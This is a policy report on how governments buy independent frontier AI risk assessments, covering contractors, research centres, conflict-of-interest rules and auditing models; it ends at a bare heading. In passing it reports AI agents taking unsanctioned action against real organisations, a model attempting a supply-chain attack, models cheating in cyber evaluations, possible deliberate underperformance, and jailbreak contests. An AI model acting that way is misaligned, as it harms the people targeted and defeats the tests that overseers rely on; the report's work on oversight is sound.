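# How governments should procure independent technical assessments of frontier AI risk

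## What does a government buy when it commissions an AI risk assessment?

A government that commissions a technical assessment of frontier AI is buying a finding, based on tests or expert analysis, about what a model can do, how it fails or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A model that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's software, and one that helps a biologist rescue a failed experiment might help someone who means harm. Governments want to know how dangerous a model is before they decide whether to restrict it, warn banks or leave it alone.

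The developer builds the model, the assessor examines it, and the sponsor, a government body, commissions and pays for the examination. Governments began testing frontier models only recently. Britain started in November 2023 through what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States soon set up a counterpart in its Commerce Department, now called CAISI. But governments have needed outside scientific advice for much longer, and most of the American institutions they might copy date from the Cold War.

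### Four products

The best-known product is a quick test of one model just before its release. UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Testers question the model, give it tasks on simulated computer networks and have experts try to get past its safeguards. The developer's launch date determines how long they have. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government vetting before release (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests but leaves little time to devise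 new ones.

A deep study of one question is not tied to a launch date. In 2024 UK AISI paid Epoch AI, a research group, to find out why AI researchers disagree about how soon AI will automate their own work, and how one might test for the relevant abilities. The institute also does such studies itself. During one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026 the institute published an investigation of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people rely on). A pre-release test might detect such behaviour, but explaining it takes separate work.

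Some governments also want continuous monitoring of the whole field. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. In late 2023, the best models succeeded in under 5% of attempts at software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded in over 40%. Producing that comparison required maintaining the tasks, keeping them from leaking and running them on successive models, which is tedious work and easy to cut from a budget.

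The last thing a government can buy is a ruling on what the evidence means when it and the developer disagree. In June 2026 the US government needed such a ruling and had nowhere to get one. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

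The cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two positions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws that were already known and that rival models on the open market could also find. An unnamed senior official added that Anthropic had not taken the government's request seriously enough (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

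Much of this quarrel was about whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that other available models did not, which an assessor can test. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's own comparison, in which every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. This is good evidence, though Anthropic had an interest in the result. Amazon was hardly neutral either, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account of their view.

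The government lifted its controls on June 30 after negotiating with Anthropic, which had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Pre-release testing had not prevented the dispute, even though the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As Anthropic conceded, the industry has no agreed way to grade the severity of a jailbreak, and governments have no agreed threshold for acting on one. An assessor asked to rule on the dispute would have needed both standards, or at least the authority to set them.

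### Why governments look outside

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in November 2025, attempts to map where American AI security expertise is. Based on public records and interviews in government, companies, universities and nonprofits, it concludes that the overwhelming majority is outside the federal government. Companies have the largest share. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, while CAISI, which one interviewee called the leading federal group for AI assessment, had slightly more than 20 staff of all kinds. Universities have deep but scattered knowledge, and many of their researchers are foreign nationals who cannot get a US security clearance. Nonprofit evaluators have rare skills but small staffs.

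These figures are rough because nobody keeps a central list of such experts and the National Security Agency does not disclose how many it has. One interviewee also thought the Energy Department's national laboratories held more talent than outsiders realise. LawAI was asking who could help in a crisis, which only partly overlaps with the question of who can run routine assessments. Still, the count would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion.

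Governments commission outside assessments in large part because AI companies pay technical staff far more than governments do. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an advocacy brief that favours the Trump administration's AI policy, puts the 2025 salary ceiling for ordinary federal technical posts at $195,200 and median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. LawAI doubts that federal budgets could ever fund hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and notes that people working on the newest systems have the most current knowledge. But the largest group of people who could assess a frontier model works for the companies that make these models.

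### Why the purchase is difficult

An AI risk assessment is close to what economists call a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. In 2024 UK AISI described model evaluation as a new and rapidly evolving science, and its later work supports that description. In 2026 it showed that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use changes the capability that testers measure. It also found cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two competent assessors could therefore report different numbers for the same model, and a sponsor without its own experts would struggle to explain why.

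Reassuring results are the hardest to check. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the skill, because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it is underperforming on purpose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to, but found no evidence by late 2025 that they did so spontaneously.

A sponsor can pay for excellent testers and still have no model for them to test, because developers can refuse access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to UK AISI, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported. The company gave no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Five months earlier, the institute had published a test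 of the original Mythos, the first model to finish its 32-step simulated network attack. Later in September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI might also withhold its new models from the institute. The American tests are voluntary too. When the White House settled their details in August, an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

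Findings also go out of date quickly. UK AISI measures cyber ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. Over a year, the first rate implies growth of about 2.8 times and the second almost sixfold, so a ministry that planned its defences around the first would have underestimated this length by a factor of about two after twelve months. Hiring someone to recheck the figure is also slow. LawAI found that even the expedited federal routes routinely take three to six months, which is roughly one doubling at the faster rate.

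### Three arrangements

A contractor is a firm or nonprofit that a government hires for a defined piece of work under an ordinary contract. Contracting is the quickest way to reach people who would never take a government job, especially if the government has signed framework contracts in advance and only needs to place an order. LawAI points out that federal conflict-of-interest rules, which can make an employee give up shares in an AI company, do not bind contractors in the same way. That is probably an advantage for an emergency repair, but it is plainly not one when the expert is assessing a company whose shares they hold.

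A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a US research center that an outside organisation runs for one sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement and special federal rules. The nonprofits MITRE and RAND run several, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory. LawAI considers these centers the government's most accessible source of AI security expertise in the near term, because the contracts already exist and many staff hold security clearances. But it does not think they have enough of the right people to do the work alone.

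An in-house body, such as UK AISI or CAISI, is part of the government and staffed mainly by government employees. It can build its own tests and keep them from year to year. But salary ceilings and slow hiring hurt it more than any other kind of assessor, and the politicians above it can reorganise it when they like.

Two older American bodies fit these categories loosely. JASON is a group of scientists, most of them professors, who have spent part of each year since 1960 studying problems for the Defense Department and other agencies. Agencies have ordered its studies through a contract with a host organisation, so it most resembles the contractors, although it chooses its own members and has lasted decades longer than most contractors' teams. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an in-house body that advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. Congress funded it, and it answered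 only to members of Congress.

### Four tests of an assessor

Independence is the freedom to reach and report a finding that someone with power over the assessor dislikes. A sponsor has to check for independence from each such party separately. A nonprofit that takes no public money may rely on a developer for access to models and on a philanthropist for salaries. A government laboratory may be independent of developers but still depend on its sponsor for funding. Party politics is another source of pressure, and the right complains about it too. The America First Policy Institute accuses the Biden administration of trying to co-opt offices such as CAISI for its diversity programmes, and wants Congress to establish CAISI in statute so that it can survive changes of government.

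Capture is a slower process in which an assessor drifts towards the interests of those it assesses or those who pay it. It can happen even to a body that began fully independent. For example, LawAI warns that experts on short loan to the government keep ties with the employers they will return to, and may favour those employers without being told to.

Continuity of expertise means that the people, the test material and the knowledge of past results will still be available when the next model is assessed. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024. LawAI noted that by late 2025 a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

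Access to secrets covers developers' unreleased models and the details of their safeguards, as well as governments' classified intelligence about what hostile states and terrorists are trying to do. An assessor who has never seen that intelligence may test for the wrong danger. According to LawAI, a US clearance at the Secret level typically takes several months, and one for the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year.

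These qualities can work against each other, as CAISI found in 2026. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials speaking anonymously said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters expect the move to bring prominence and perhaps money to a body that gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Both expectations are reasonable, because an office that can get the center classified briefings and a hearing from the president can also ask it to keep a result quiet. The center had stopped publishing its assessments by August, apparently before the request, so the new reporting line may not be the reason it stopped.

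## Can ordinary contractors judge AI risk independently?

An ordinary contract seems to give an assessment some protection from politics, since the contractor's staff have other clients and no minister can dismiss them, but the buyer still has some influence over the finding. That influence comes from writing the question, picking the firm, commenting on the draft and deciding whether to order more work. Most of it is legitimate. For example, a ministry worried about biological weapons is entitled to ask about them.

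### From work statement to renewal

The statement of work for an AI assessment tells the contractor which models to test, which dangers to test for and how much effort to put in. These choices can determine the result before anyone runs a test. UK AISI found that an agent's measured capability changes with the computing power it may use, so an agency that writes a low cap into the contract will probably get a low estimate of the danger, even from an honest contractor. The June 2026 dispute depended on what rival models could do, which a contract to test Fable 5 alone would not have covered.

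Under the conflict-of-interest rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (*Subpart 9.5*, 2026), which governs most US federal purchases, agencies should normally write their own work statements. A contractor that helps write one may then supply the services only if it is the sole source, took part in the development and design work, or was one of several contractors that helped with the drafting. An agency without AI specialists could therefore have four evaluators help draft the statement and still let all four bid, though they may well share the same blind spots.

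Next the agency either holds a competition or makes a sole-source award, which means going directly to one supplier. US law allows a sole-source award when only one firm can do the work or when the need is urgent, among other grounds, and an agency buying a frontier AI assessment could often claim both. Competition makes officials publish their criteria and compare offers against them, but they can still guess what each bidder will conclude, because the field is small and many evaluators have published their views on AI risk. A buyer who wants an alarming or reassuring report therefore has a fair idea of whom to hire.

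The form of payment can also affect the finding. In July 2026 the FAR Council, which maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, revised the regulation's text on contract types to carry out an executive order preferring fixed prices, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026). Under a fixed price, every extra day that testers spend attacking a model's safeguards reduces the contractor's profit. This matters much more for safety testing than for buying ordinary goods, because a reassuring result is reliable only if the testers tried hard to break the safeguards.

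The contractor usually delivers a report, sometimes with the test material and raw results. An agency that receives only the report cannot rerun the tests on the next model and has to go back to the same firm. Officials often see a draft first. They may correct an error about a classified programme or ask for softer wording, and readers of the final version cannot tell which kind of change the officials made.

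The agency pays after acceptance, when it confirms that the work meets the contract. Officials have plenty of room to reject an unwelcome result if the contract asks for a "comprehensive" assessment, but little if it defines the work by its method, such as 200 hours of attacks by people with stated skills.

The need to win renewal can also influence a contractor's judgment. Many federal contracts run for a year with options to extend, which the government has no duty to exercise. A firm with thirty clients can absorb the loss of one contract, but a small evaluator with one large government contract has to think about next year's payroll when it words its summary. Its assessments can drift towards its sponsor's views without anyone giving an order or leaving a written record.

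### Conflicts of interest under US rules

American procurement rules do little about pressure from the buyer. They deal mainly with conflicts created by the contractor's other work and interests, which they call organizational conflicts of interest. Lawyers distinguish three kinds, which the Defense Department traced in an old rule proposal to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision on a disputed contract. The fullest official definitions are in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule that three agencies proposed in the Federal Register in January 2025.

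Biased ground rules arise when a contractor's work on one government contract lets it influence the requirements or selection criteria for another. Suppose CAISI hires a firm to write the standard for cyber tests, and the firm writes one that only its own simulated networks meet, then bids to run the tests. The firm may have written the standard in good faith, since engineers tend to think their own method is the right one.

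A bidder has unequal access to information when it holds government information that its rivals lack. An evaluator on a classified contract might learn which biological tasks most worry the intelligence agencies, and then bid for an unclassified contract to build biology tests. The current FAR also requires a contractor that sees other firms' proprietary information while advising the government to sign agreements with those firms and use the information only for the purpose for which they gave it. This rule would cover an evaluator that examines one developer's unreleased safeguards and sells safeguards to another.

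A contractor has impaired objectivity when it has a reason to give less than impartial advice. One example is a firm that tests OpenAI's model for the government while OpenAI is the firm's largest customer. The proposed definition covers "financial or other interests", and the FAR applies to nonprofits too, so a charity whose donors expect frightening results could also have a conflict. A firewall, which keeps information from passing between two teams in a firm, helps protect secrets but does very little for objectivity, because everybody in the firm still knows who the largest customer is.

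Congress ordered clearer conflict-of-interest rules in December 2022, after a consultancy had advised drug companies and their federal regulator at the same time, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. In a similar example already in the FAR, a contractor that helps a regulator design a system for licence applications and process them should not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterwards. Applied to clearance for releasing AI models, the same restriction would stop a firm from testing a developer's model for the government while consulting for that developer. The ban could not be permanent, because every such restriction must end on a set date or after an identifiable event.

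The FAR's specific rule on evaluation services fits less well, because it covers contractors who evaluate offers from companies that want to sell something to the government. A model awaiting release is not an offer of that kind, so a risk assessment falls under the general principle against conflicting roles, and the contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) has to use judgment. The officer must award the contract to the winning bidder unless there is no way to avoid or mitigate the conflict. Senior officials can also waive the rules in writing when they decide that applying them would not serve the government's interest. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, agencies will be tempted to grant waivers often.

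The Trump administration's rewrite of the whole FAR has left the conflict-of-interest rules almost untouched so far. Since 2025 nearly all agencies have adopted interim texts in place of the codified ones. The Defense Department has used the interim Part 9, which contains these rules, since February 17, 2026, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026). Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows that the provisions on waivers, officers' duties, general rules and examples survive nearly word for word, mostly with "must" in place of "shall". Elsewhere in Part 9, the interim text drops a paragraph relevant to AI, which let officers set special standards for all bidders when a job needed unusual expertise or facilities. The loss is probably small, because an agency can still require secure computers or a trained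 biologist in its work statement.

According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the FAR Council's September 2026 proposed rules include Part 9, and comments closed on October 19, but the council has not said when it will issue final rules. Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45* reports that the council left the January 2025 proposal to a separate rulemaking. The codified text of March 2026 therefore still does not name or define the three kinds of conflict.

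Besides defining terms, that proposal would have required bidders to disclose their conflicts, name any professional standards that bind them, and report new conflicts that arose during the work. The contract would have included their plan for managing a conflict. But under the same Federal Register notice, an officer could also have accepted the risk of impaired objectivity if the benefit of hiring the firm outweighed it. Frontier AI testing is a scarce skill, so that exception could easily become routine.

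### A report that its sponsor disowned

The State Department made an early purchase of this kind from Gladstone AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the four-person firm, founded a year earlier to write such reports and brief officials, interviewed more than 200 people working in and around AI. GZERO dates the commission to November 2022, but a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* dates it to October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The summary describes the job as assessing "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". Gladstone finished the report in February 2024 and published it on March 11. Writing in *TIME* that day, Billy Perrigo cited public records that put the contract's value at $250,000.

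Gladstone recommended policies as well as describing risks. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), it proposed interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, then stronger government capacity, a new US regulatory agency and finally international rules. Perrigo reported that Gladstone also wanted Congress to ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told *TIME* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban. The report carried a notice at the front that its recommendations did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government.

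This is a fairly good record of independence from the sponsor. The department paid for recommendations that went far beyond its powers, and the public could read them. The disclaimer probably made this easier, but it also meant that nobody in government had to respond to the report.

The method is harder to defend. To protect its sources, Gladstone did not name the laboratories behind its security findings. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that some employees took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work. Testing a model would not reveal this habit, so interviews were the right tool. But a reader cannot tell whether this happened at one company or five, or how the firm chose the 200 people it spoke to. Gladstone also earned its income from government interest in AI danger, which gave it a mild conflict of its own. The January 2025 proposal would not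 catch that conflict in a purchase of this size today, because it exempts contracts below the simplified acquisition threshold, the ceiling for small purchases with lighter paperwork, which rose from $250,000 to $350,000 in October 2025.

### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

Scale AI, which builds tests and evaluation tools for governments and businesses, works with CAISSI under a different kind of agreement. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that most older benchmarks used openly harmful requests, while DualChem contains realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm.

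Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was differed widely from the experts', and they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift, the help a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows. Measuring uplift directly would require comparing novices with and without the model.

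The two sides announced their partnership in February 2025 as a cooperative research and development agreement. By law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but cannot pay its partner. Because the agreement is not a procurement contract, the FAR's conflict-of-interest rules do not apply. Four months later Meta, which develops its own AI models, agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, without voting rights. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work.

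If CAISSI had bought DualChem under an ordinary contract, its officials would have had to consider all three kinds of conflict. Scale helped write a test that the government may use on the models of Meta and its competitors. Scale also knows the questions, which it keeps secret so that models cannot learn them in training. And a poor score for a Meta model could embarrass Meta, which is Scale's largest outside investor. Nothing in the results that FedScoop reported suggests favouritism, and most of them are averages that don't make any company look good.

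CAISI kept some control over the tests. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that analysis and policy decisions belong to the government. He also said the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" in any field officials care about. An agency that accepts this offer gets good tests cheaply but becomes dependent on a firm partly owned by an AI developer. The agency could limit the harm from this dependence by writing some questions itself and never showing them to Scale.

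### Suppliers in Brussels and London

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, held a conventional competition for technical assistance on AI safety. The work was worth about €9.08 million, roughly a year's budget for CAISSI, and was split into six lots. Five covered risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. This division lets a small biology group bid without expertise in hacking, and keeps one supplier from defining every risk.

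European law can also force developers to give outside experts access to their models, which an American contract cannot do. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A strict reading of that condition would exclude most technology consultancies, since they sell AI systems of some kind. The Commission will have to choose between having few eligible experts and allowing the conflicts of interest the law was meant to prevent.

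UK AISI has already faced this problem with one of its suppliers, Faculty, a London consultancy that has worked on how people misuse language models and get around their safeguards. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that Faculty resold other companies' models, notably OpenAI's, and advised on their use, though it did not develop frontier models itself. A year later Accenture, which has partnerships with several AI developers, agreed to buy Faculty. A reseller benefits when customers trust the product, and the sale shows how a supplier's interests can change after a government has checked them. None of this shows that Faculty slanted its work for the institute.

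The institute has also worked with Gray Swan, an American firm that sells protection for AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public contest they held with several developers in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Gray Swan gains when existing safeguards look weak, but one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates an opposite interest. The open contest reduced both worries because outsiders did the attacking. UK AISI also has its own technical staff, who can repeat a supplier's tests. A ministry without such staff would have to take the results on trust.

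### A randomised test of who pays the auditor

These cases show that conflicts exist, but not how much they change findings. The best causal evidence of that comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The state already required certain factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid.

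The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which they assigned each factory an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A separate technical team visited some of the factories soon after the auditor and measured the same chimneys again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported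 more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

The finding about honesty applies to AI better than the remedy does. A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in the same position as the Gujarati factory, and there is no obvious reason to expect software evaluators to resist the pressure better than pollution auditors did. Concern for their reputation might help AI evaluators resist it, since they are few and publish under their own names, while a Gujarati auditor's report went into a government file.

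The remedy depends on conditions that AI testing mostly lacks. Gujarat had many audit firms to draw from, but randomly choosing among three or four AI evaluators would change little. The state could also compel factories to admit an auditor, whereas American and British testing is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse access. The European power under Article 92 comes closer to compulsion. Repeat measurement is also harder, because two honest teams using different tools can get different results from the same model. A second team could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests with the same settings, which would catch fabricated or careless results but not a bad choice of test.

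The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change had the largest effect. Its results may also depend on the regulator having wanted accurate readings. An agency that hopes for a particular answer about an AI model could appoint the assessor, pay it from public money and still get a finding biased toward that answer.

### The case for private auditors

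Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for relying mainly on private auditors. The paper has dozens of contributors from evaluators, universities and policy groups, not all of whom endorse every claim. It argues that publishing everything is not a solution, because much of the information that matters about a developer's safety is confidential, often for good reason. Self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries, and governments may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to do all the work themselves. Under the proposal, nonprofit and commercial auditors would get deep access to confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

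The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would assess the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, including risks from models used only inside the company. Such an audit would cover the kind of practice described in Gladstone's story about laptops in coffee shops. Findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, which is sensible because test results go out of date quickly.

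Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. The first is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. The second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires more access to private information and less trust in the company's statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out the third or fourth. So for now, a government that relies on these audits must accept that a determined company might fool the auditor.

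Under this plan, the government would supervise auditors and do little testing itself. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Governments would also make audits a condition for selling frontier AI to the state, which would give developers a commercial reason to grant auditors access. This would cost taxpayers little, but the government would no longer write the statement of work. An official with an unusual, urgent question about one model would still need to hire a contractor to answer it.

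The paper's argument about capacity is convincing, and it agrees with LawAI's map of where the expertise is. Its weak point is payment. The paper proposes several measures that would help: mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An appendix also discusses the risks of payment by the audited company and calls for urgent exploration of the alternatives. But none of the paper's eight recommended next steps changes who pays the auditor. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this change should come first, because an audit industry that develops while relying on developers' fees will resist it later.

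Financial auditing is a partial test of the supervisor they have in mind. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, and an oversight board inspects the work afterwards. In its 2023 inspections, the board's staff estimated that about 46% of the audits they reviewed had at least one failure to gather enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is presumably lower. Still, two decades of inspection have not made reliable work routine, even though accounting rules are far more settled than those for AI evaluation. The inspectors did find the failures, which Gujarat's regulator had not managed to do before the experiment. A similar board for AI would need inspectors skilled enough to find them too, and would have to recruit from the same small pool as the auditors and the developers.

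Some contributors also work for organisations that would gain from a market in audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which are leading evaluators, and a company that insures AI risks. Governments should not dismiss the argument for this reason, but they should take the contributors' interest into account.

### Evaluators whom developers let in

Two developers have meanwhile made their own arrangements. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", that it was bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes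 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In both cases the developer selects the evaluator. OpenAI's choice of four evaluators is safer, because if one omits something, another is more likely to reveal it, provided that their scopes overlap. Anthropic relies more heavily on a single group but seems to let it see more. A right to require narrow redactions gives a developer less power than a general right to redact confidential information, since a developer can call almost anything about an unreleased model confidential. It will also matter a lot whether readers can see where a company has cut something and whether an evaluator may publicly object.

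Money is a less visible influence. METR says its practice has been to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. Apollo has done paid work for developers. Goodfire, a commercial company, is one of OpenAI's assessors, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic is a shareholder, having invested in 2025. That stake might make Goodfire stricter with OpenAI, but American procurement rules would still treat it as a possible conflict of interest. Those rules do not apply to private agreements between companies.

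An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may give it less access next time, and its scientific standing rests on seeing models that others cannot. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Those examiners also work among the people they assess and may come to share their views. But the regulator appoints them and decides what they examine, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot end the arrangement.

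## How do federally funded research centers work, and what does MITRE's record show?

A small evaluator worried about its next contract has a commercial incentive to soften its findings, and so does a consultancy that resells OpenAI's models. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) have much less of this incentive, because each works for its sponsor over many years and gives up most other business in return.

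The government set up the first of these centers during the Second World War because it needed scientists faster than the civil service could hire them. It paid contractors to run laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which helped build the atomic bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors. This exemption is still the main attraction for an agency that wants AI researchers.

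### The terms of the bargain

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an FFRDC must meet a special, long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor existing contractors can meet "as effectively". People have argued for decades about what that phrase means. On a strict reading, the agency may send the center only work that nobody else can do, while a looser reading allows any work the center does better. AI testing would qualify more easily under the looser reading, since METR, Apollo Research and several firms already do it.

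The center may see more than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive government data and government suppliers' trade secrets. An AI center could therefore compare classified intelligence about a hostile state's plans with a developer's account of its safeguards. But the regulation does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

The center must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose all its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. These duties protect it better from commercial pressure than from political pressure. The agency can check whether the center takes money from an AI company, but the duties do not stop officials who dislike a finding from ordering less work the next year.

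A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) may not bid against private firms for federal work, except for contracts to run an FFRDC. It may work for other agencies if its sponsor agrees and the private sector cannot supply what they need. The ban on bidding covers only the center, so its parent organisation may run the center in one division and sell services from another.

The agreement lasts up to five years, and the head of the agency can renew it for up to five more after a review. Reviewers ask whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, and whether the center has kept its objectivity and expertise. Renewal can become routine. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the government also withdrew FFRDC status from 57 centers between 1968 and 1995.

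Before it sets up a center, an agency must also show that it employs enough experts to judge the center's work. An FFRDC therefore cannot fully replace government expertise, which is a problem for a ministry that wants one to make up for its lack of AI specialists.

### Three types of center

Research laboratories develop and test new technology. Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy. Systems engineering centers help an agency specify, buy and test complicated equipment, and they often judge the work of commercial suppliers. In 2021 there were 27 laboratories, ten study centers and five systems engineering centers.

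AI assessment would draw on all three types of center. Inventing a test for dangerous biological knowledge is laboratory work, advising whether to restrict a model is policy analysis, and checking a developer's safeguards against a government standard is closest to systems engineering. An agency should decide which type it mainly wants, because that affects whom the center hires and how closely it works with companies.

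The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. It was 42 in 2021 and 41 in February 2026, when the Energy Department sponsored 16 and the Defense Department ten, according to Legis1. The centers spent $31.8 billion on R&D in the 2025 fiscal year, up about 35% from $23.5 billion in 2020 before adjusting for inflation, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics in *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). The often-quoted figure of $15.4 billion for 2020 is not comparable because it counts the money that agencies committed to the centers, not what the centers spent.

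As a group, FFRDCs depend almost entirely on the federal government for money. It supplied 98.4% of the 2025 total. Businesses supplied $257 million, or less than 1%, according to the statistics center's table *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*.

### Who sat on the boards

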